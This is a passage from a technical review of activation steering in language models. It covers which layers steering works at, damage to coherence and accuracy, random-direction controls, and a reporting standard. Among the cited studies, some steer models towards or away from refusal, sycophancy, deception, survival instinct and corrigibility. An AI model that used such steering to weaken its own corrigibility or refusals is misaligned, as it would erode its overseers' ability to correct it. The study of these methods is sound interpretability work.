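Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, but in several layers instead of one. They suggest that larger models spread such functions more widely. These two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

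### Predicting which layers will work

The usable range of steering strengths depends heavily on the layer. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion by fixed addition, steering worked best at layer 29, but beyond layer 30, high strengths severely damaged coherence. Compassion is presumably spread through the model in the same way whichever layer someone steers, so its distribution alone can't explain the difference.

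*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports how many refusal-related features could change a model's behaviour within a fixed range of steering strengths. In Gemma 2 9B, 73 of 75 features succeeded at layer 20, but only 54 of 100 did at layer 36. Steering with many of the remaining features reduced refusals, but not enough to reach the threshold. The same coefficient may also have produced a smaller relative change at layer 36.

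Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to predict the right layer without steering. He used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. If the activation partway through "Paris is the capital of" already gives "France" as the most probable token, the lens counts it as correct. He also trained a small neural network to recover the answer from each activation, which can detect information that the output step can't read directly. Comparing the two gives three cases:

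| Trained network | Logit lens | Billa's interpretation | Difference-of-means steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The layer doesn't yet represent the concept | Fails, as would any method |
| Succeeds | Fails | The concept is there, but not in a form the output step can read | Fails, though other methods may work |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The concept is aligned with the output | Works |

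Across 24 sets of simple prompts and five models, the lens's highest accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect, with coefficients of 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma 2 2B, steering from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of steering at the middle layer had no effect.

The prediction sometimes fails. For geography questions in Gemma, the lens recommended layer 25, but steering there had only 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22. On questions about odd and even numbers, the lens was right 27% of the time, but steering barely worked because the vector didn't favour the word "odd".

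Billa's tests also measured single-token answers. Steering towards a token should work best where the output step can already decode that token, so part of the correlation is unsurprising. The pattern may differ for broader behaviours. Billa found that steering refusal works at the middle layer of a small Llama model, and Louapre's tower feature was also at a middle layer.

Even so, the middle row of the table shows that a concept can be hard to steer at one layer for reasons unrelated to its spread across layers. Weak steering would do nothing because the vector doesn't make the right words more likely, and strong steering would break the text. Someone who tested only that layer might wrongly conclude that the concept was spread across layers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that testing one fixed layer can make steering seem unreliable when it would work well at another. The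 layers where steering worked well tended to be those where difference vectors from 500 pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

### Later layers that compensate

Even when a steering vector is added at a well-chosen layer, later layers may counteract it. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments that remove part of a model instead of adding a vector. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another partly made up for the loss. They also found that late feed-forward blocks reduce the score of the most probable token.

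*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that when a single attention head was removed, the rest of the model compensated for the loss. This happened in several model families. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation, and part from small groups of neurons.

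If later layers correct for a steering vector as if it were an error, the range of usable steering strengths could be narrow. Those layers would cancel weak steering, and stronger steering would get through only when it was large enough to cause damage. The narrow range would again have nothing to do with how many layers compute the concept.

But it isn't clear that results from removal apply to addition. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream vector, in which case normalisation scales up what remains. Adding a long vector usually lengthens it, so normalisation scales down everything else. The large deviation that persisted after steering at layer 17 also suggests that later layers don't simply erase the added vector, although part of that deviation could have been those layers' response to it.

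McKenzie and colleagues distinguish the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B from the Hydra effect because the model corrects itself in its text, whereas the Hydra effect's compensation between layers happens invisibly within a single token.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model with a form of compensation built in. Its feed-forward blocks can read only a small number of active features, so each block can filter out unusual parts of a steered activation. As steering got stronger, the model's fluency fell more slowly than an ordinary model's, and its peak score for the steered concept was higher (about 0.23, compared with 0.18). Compensation can therefore widen the usable range of steering strengths if it removes the harmful side effects and leaves the concept intact.

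### Reading, changing and computing

The claim that a concept is spread across layers can mean that researchers can read it at many layers, that they need to change it at many layers, or that the model computes it at many layers. Each of these can be true without the others.

How accurately a classifier can read a concept from a layer shows little about whether steering there will work. Simple classifiers in Billa's experiments were over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues steered refusal, sycophancy and style more effectively when they chose attention heads by their estimated causal effect on the text than when they chose them with classifiers.

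Reading a concept at a layer also reveals little about where the model computes it. In Izawa and colleagues' smaller models, the persona's direction in the residual stream changed sharply at the layer with the style modulation heads, then stayed nearly constant to the end. The persona was therefore present at every later layer, although much of it came from one. To check this, they disabled the heads in Qwen that contributed most. Removing those in layers 20, 15 and 19 greatly weakened the persona without reducing coherence, while removing similar heads in two other layers had little effect. So even here, more than one layer was probably involved.

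Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows how the layer where an edit changes a state can differ from the layer where the model computes it. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves in two abstract puzzles and write down the current state after each move. At layer 12, they edited part of the activation for one written state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

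A small change at one layer was enough in both puzzles, but the later computation differed between them. In the first puzzle, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In the second, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and four connections together accounted for 69%. The edit's success did not reveal this difference, which Shih and colleagues found only by disabling components one at a time.

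The same limit applies when steering fails. A narrow usable range shows that a particular vector is a poor way to change the concept at a particular layer, but not where the model computes the concept. It would start to be evidence about that if steering also failed with better vectors and at other layers, if a consistent push across several layers succeeded with no more disturbance to unrelated text, and if disabling any small group of components left the concept largely intact.

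## How to measure and report coherence against strength

Researchers find the usable range by steering a model at a series of strengths, scoring the text at each one, and plotting the scores. To support a claim about how the model represents a concept, they also need a strength scale that is comparable across layers, separate scores for the behaviour and for each kind of damage, and a second curve made with a different direction. Without the second curve, they can't tell how much of the decline is specific to the concept and how much any steering of that size would cause.

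### Steering within a budget

Raj asked how far someone can steer a model before the damage exceeds a fixed limit. The study covered Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It tested seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AIs.

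At each layer, Raj rescaled the seven contrastive vectors to the same length, so that a given α added an equally long vector for every behaviour. Raj also reported the relative dose η. The behaviour score was the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour when it had to choose between two answers.

To choose a layer, Raj steered each layer at α = 1 and α = −1 and found the one where the two settings differed most. Raj then tried nine values of α from −2 to 2 at that layer and at the four layers on either side, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the network in the Llama and Mistral models, and 63% to 70% in Qwen.

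Raj checked for damage only after that, using MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). The budgets were accuracy drops of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength fitted a budget only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change stayed within it on all three tests. If accuracy fell by 1 point, with an interval from −2.5 to +0.5, that strength would fit the 3-point budget but not the 1-point one.

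From the strengths that stayed within the budget, Raj chose the one with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if none helped. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still clearly changed as intended and accuracy stayed within the budget on all three tests. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases for each budget.

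| Budget | Cases with any steering | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The average behavioural gain was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions Raj used to choose the settings (0.125). At the tightest budget, most failures were due to lost accuracy. Of the 24 settings, 23 kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 stayed within the accuracy limit.

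Some of those failures may be sampling error, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The model's true accuracy stays the same, but with 1,500 questions the confidence interval for the change in accuracy still extends about 1 point either way. Such a setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on a single test, and it has to pass three tests. So the jump from 37.5% to 72.7% partly depends on the number of questions Raj used.

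### Damage that the budget missed

Settings chosen for the 3-point budget still harmed abilities that the budget did not test. Raj tried these settings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, and accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Because the test used only 64 problems, the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, with larger rises at higher relative doses (rank correlation 0.82).

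Raj also had the models write free-form replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model scored the behaviour in each reply from 0 to 4, with no label showing which replies were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Hallucination increased both when the model was steered towards it and when it was steered away from it, which suggests that steering was making the model less accurate in general. Someone who had only steered towards hallucination would have reported a success.

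These averages leave out some of the worst replies. When a reply reached 2,056 tokens without ending, Raj ran it again with a limit of 4,096. If it still didn't end, Raj removed it along with the other two replies to the same prompt. This removed only 12 of 288 sets (4%), but all 12 came from Llama 3.1. In that model, 7 of 24 replies never ended when steered away from refusal, and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. The judge's scores therefore omit failure rates of 29% and 21% in those two conditions, which we know only from the counts Raj published.

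Testing every ability is impossible, so it would help to be able to predict from the vectors which other behaviours steering would disturb. Raj tested this by steering one behaviour at a relative dose of 0.20 and measuring the other six, at seven depths in each model. Across 1,176 measurements, the similarity between two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.290 with the effect of steering one on the other, which is weak but well beyond chance. The correlation was only 0.042 when Raj ignored the signs and compared sizes, so similarity weakly predicts the direction in which another behaviour will move but is almost no help in predicting how far.

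### Random directions as a control

Raj compared 109 distinct settings with three kinds of control, using 20 control directions of each kind per setting. The last column counts the settings where the learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls. With 20 directions, this is close to beating all of them.

| Control | What it has in common with the learned vector | Learned vector clearly better |
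|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Length | 105 of 109 |
| Vector from shuffled labels | Length, examples and method | 79 of 109 |
| Random direction of equal disruption | Effect on predictions for unrelated prompts | 92 of 109 |

The controls' average gain was close to zero in all three cases, compared with 0.124 for the learned vectors. The counts are better evidence than these averages. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so the controls' gains and losses could cancel out even if every direction had a large effect.

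Disruption here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far steering changes the model's next-token probabilities:

KL = Σ p(z) · log [ p(z) / q(z) ]

The sum runs over every token z, with p the unsteered probability and q the steered one. If a model is choosing between two tokens and steering changes their probabilities from 50:50 to 71:29, the divergence is about 0.1. That is the level used in *SteerCheck*, which gives a reason for preferring KL to length. For small pushes,

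KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

where c is the strength, v is the steering vector, and F is a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one vector as for another of equal length, the first needs only half the strength to disrupt the predictions equally. Matching by length would therefore give the first vector a much larger effective dose.

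*SteerCheck* tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 logits. 320 random directions that caused equal disruption raised it by 1.12 on average, and none reached 4.23. So an arbitrary direction would have produced about a quarter of the apparent effect. This may be because the unsteered model leaned towards the sycophantic answer, so anything that made it less certain would have looked like an improvement.

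Shuffled labels are an awkward control because the vector they produce can still resemble the real one. The method swaps the positive and negative examples in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, then averages the differences. If the differences all lie roughly along one line, they partly cancel, but what remains still lies along that line. Rescaling it to the usual length then restores much of the original vector. In *SteerCheck*, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 outperformed the real vector, and their cosines with it were between 0.80 and 0.93. This overlap may also be why the learned vectors did less well against Raj's shuffled controls. *SteerCheck* recommends publishing these cosines, which takes no extra runs of the model.

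The same data weaken any claim to have found *the* direction for a concept. Directions whose cosine similarity to the real vector was about 0.3 produced 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.7 produced 91%. These averages pool different kinds of random direction, from one layer of one model. Still, a vector can work well without closely matching whatever direction the model uses.

The behaviour score can mislead too if the test contains only mistaken users, because a model that contradicts everybody then looks less sycophantic. The researchers also tested vectors in two models on 64 facts, each with one user who was wrong about it and one who was right. They scored each model in two ways. Steering raised the score for wrong users in all four cases, but in three of them it lowered the score for users who were right.

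The matching in *SteerCheck* is of limited use for strong steering because it holds only at a single mild level of disruption, far below the point where text collapses. *SteerCheck* warns against extrapolating from that level. Someone comparing whole curves would have to match the control again at every strength.

### What an average can hide

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set the most widely copied way of scoring steered text. For each of 500 concepts, they steered two Gemma models at 14 strengths on ten instructions, generating up to 128 tokens each time. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge model's ratings, from 0 to 2, for concept (C), instruction following (I) and fluency (F):

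overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half, so that a strength that did well by chance would not inflate the result.

The order of averaging greatly affects the result. The Eiffel Tower model had mean scores of 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three numbers is 1.00, but the average of the harmonic means of individual answers was 0.44. Suppose one answer ignores the tower but is otherwise perfect, scoring 0, 2 and 2, and another is gibberish about the tower, scoring 2, 0 and 0. Each of the three averages is 1, so their harmonic mean is also 1, even though both answers are useless and each has a harmonic mean of 0.

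The average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one criterion. Any zero makes an answer's harmonic mean zero, and the lowest harmonic mean above zero is 1, for an answer that scores 1 on every criterion. At most 44% of the answers can therefore have avoided a zero. By the same reasoning, at least 83% of the answers steered with sparse-autoencoder features in *AxBench* had at least one zero, because their average was 0.165.

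Averaging a single score across answers also hides how the scores are spread. Suppose 50 of 100 answers get a fluency score of 2 and the other 50 get 0. The average is 1, the same as if every answer had scored 1. In the first case, the strength works for some prompts but is too high for others, so adjusting it for each prompt might solve the problem. In the second, none of the answers are good. Only the first case requires an explanation of why the model stays fluent on some prompts but not others.

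Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found a split like this in *Mind the Performance Gap*, which tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several features. They tried 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, and behaviour scores clustered at 1 (no effect) and 5 (a complete effect). They take this to mean that steering usually either succeeds entirely or fails. But part of the split comes from mixing behaviours. Without any steering, answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for sounding professional and 1.0 for humour, so a plot of the spread is much easier to interpret for one behaviour at a time.

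### Comparing many features at once

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features at nine settings between −20 and 20. Steering barely affected MMLU accuracy between −5 and 5, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that all 29 features shared the same limits.

A shared limit suggests that the size of the push matters more than the concept, because we would expect limits to vary if each concept had its own boundary in activation space. But if the nine settings were evenly spaced, they would be 5 apart, and features with limits anywhere between 5 and 10 would appear to share the same limit. A finer sweep, reported in relative doses, would be a much better test.

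Steering also had side effects even when accuracy stayed flat. Moving a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. The researchers steered the user's question as well as the answer, so at higher strengths some wrong answers may have come from misreading the question.

### Why prompting belongs on the plot

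An instruction in the prompt can often produce the same behaviour as a steering vector, so prompting is a useful baseline even when the aim isn't to choose between the two methods. If the prompted model writes fluently about the Eiffel Tower, the gibberish under steering must come from the intervention rather than from an inability to write fluently about the topic. Prompting also shows how much the behaviour itself lowers quality, since any answer about tax gets a little worse when it has to mention the Eiffel Tower.

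*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie. Llama 3.1 8B was steered at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient increased, the trait score rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. On scales of 0 to 100, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance. Prompted answers from two models averaged about 88 for coherence, and 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance. These averages cover all trials, so if the strongest coefficients are included, the steered averages understate how well steering works at its best setting.

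How well steering produced the trait depended on the type of behaviour:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only one layer, and steering toward knowledge about people may work better at another.

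Bas and Novak also report that vectors built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. As with Hao and colleagues' vectors, this may partly reflect a smaller dose, because the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples.

Other comparisons mostly favour prompting. In *AxBench*, prompting had an average overall score of 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors. Sprejer and colleagues found that Auto Steer produced stronger behaviour than prompting, but accuracy was 46% rather than 66% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 73% rather than 87% in the 70-billion one. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 23 methods on two Gemma models and plotted concept scores against a combined measure of side effects. No activation-steering method expressed the concept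 more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. Their curves stop where the concept score peaks, which is sensible for choosing a method but leaves out the strengths at which text collapses.

A low score may still result from the vector used. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used training examples to help select and label sparse-autoencoder features. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on *AxBench*. Much of the original gap between the two methods therefore came from how people had selected and labelled the features.

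Comparisons between methods are fairer when text quality is equal, as in Izawa and colleagues' tests of attention heads. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) adjusted each method's strength until coherence reached 80 out of 100, then compared how strongly the trait appeared. They repeated the comparison with coherence matched to the prompted model's.

### A reporting standard

Each item in the table addresses a way in which a published curve can mislead.

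| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Relative dose at every point | α is not comparable between vectors, layers or models |
| Layer and tokens steered | The same vector can behave differently at another layer, and steering the question may change how the model reads it |
| Decoding settings and length limit | Greedy decoding encourages loops, penalties suppress them, and longer replies give them more chances to start |
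| Both signs | If both raise the behaviour score, the cause is probably general damage |
| Separate rates for fixation, loops, other incoherence and early endings | One combined score can't distinguish too little steering from too much |
| Spread across prompts, for each behaviour | Half perfect and half ruined looks the same as uniformly mediocre |
| Discarded outputs, by condition | The missing outputs are often the failures |
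| Random directions, matched by length and by disruption | They show how much any push would have done |
| A prompted model | It shows how much quality the behaviour costs without steering |
| Results on new prompts, with settings frozen | The best of many noisy settings looks better than it is |

Answers can be discarded during scoring, which is easy to overlook. Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing when the judge model refused to rate it or put too little probability on any number. If judges do this more often with gibberish, the average score will be too high at the strengths where the text is worst. Recording such answers as failures, or at least counting them at each strength, would avoid the problem.

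To test whether a vector specifically promotes a behaviour, a researcher should compare it with random directions that cause equal disruption. Random directions of equal length are the right controls for testing whether the concept's direction is unusually damaging, because matching by disruption removes most of the difference in damage that the researcher wants to measure.

With 50 prompts at each strength, an observed failure rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Reliably distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 200 prompts per strength. A sweep with ten prompts can show roughly where coherence collapses, but not much about the shape of the collapse.

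### What the shape of a curve can support

The difference between the learned vector and its controls is the most informative result. If the learned vector brings out the concept far more than random directions that disrupt the text equally, the later layers must treat its direction differently from most others. If the text also becomes incoherent at a lower steering strength than with random directions of equal length, the direction probably overlaps with something the model needs for writing. Neither finding shows that this is the only direction for the concept, or that the model represents the concept as a straight line.

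A decline in coherence is almost useless as evidence without such a gap, because every explanation of the damage predicts a decline, whether that explanation involves a curved manifold, an entangled vector or a prompt that has lost its influence. The rise and fall of the concept score is not much more useful. Wu and colleagues found that the score rose and then fell at the earlier layers they tested, but mostly kept rising at the later ones. The concepts came from the same kind of list each time, so the concept alone can't explain the rise and fall.

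Small improvements at low strengths can reveal more than the collapse. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed the gains or turned them into losses. A generic disturbance probably wouldn't help in one direction and hurt in the other. They attribute the pattern to entangled concepts. A steering vector that overlapped with a direction for doing the task should produce this pattern, as in the modified formula for utility log-odds.

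Several ordinary processes can produce a sharp threshold, so it need not reflect a boundary in activation space. Greedy decoding switches from one word to another as soon as their probabilities cross. Gradual changes become steps when a judge can only give scores of 0, 1 or 2. Loops sharpen the curve further, because a single bad token can start one that ruins the rest of a reply.

Suppose each token has a small chance of starting a loop that never ends. The table gives the share of replies that would end up looping.

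| Chance per token | 128-token replies | 512-token replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 6% | 23% |
| 1 in 200 | 47% | 92% |

If the chance of failure per token rises by less than half a percentage point, the longer replies go from mostly fine to mostly ruined. The same model would therefore seem to have a much lower limit on steering strength in a study with long replies than in one with short replies, even if its activations at the start of the text were the same. Cao and colleagues found a steep drop in coherent answers between strengths of 1 and 3, and they were right to caution that this does not establish a phase transition.

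Averaging across prompts can cause the opposite mistake, making sudden collapses look gradual. If ten prompts each produce fluent text up to a limit and gibberish beyond it, and the limits are spread evenly between relative doses of 0.3 and 1.2, average fluency falls gradually in a nearly straight line, even though each prompt collapses suddenly. Plotting each prompt's collapse point separately would reveal this, and would also supply the data for comparing each prompt's collapse with its distance from normal activations.
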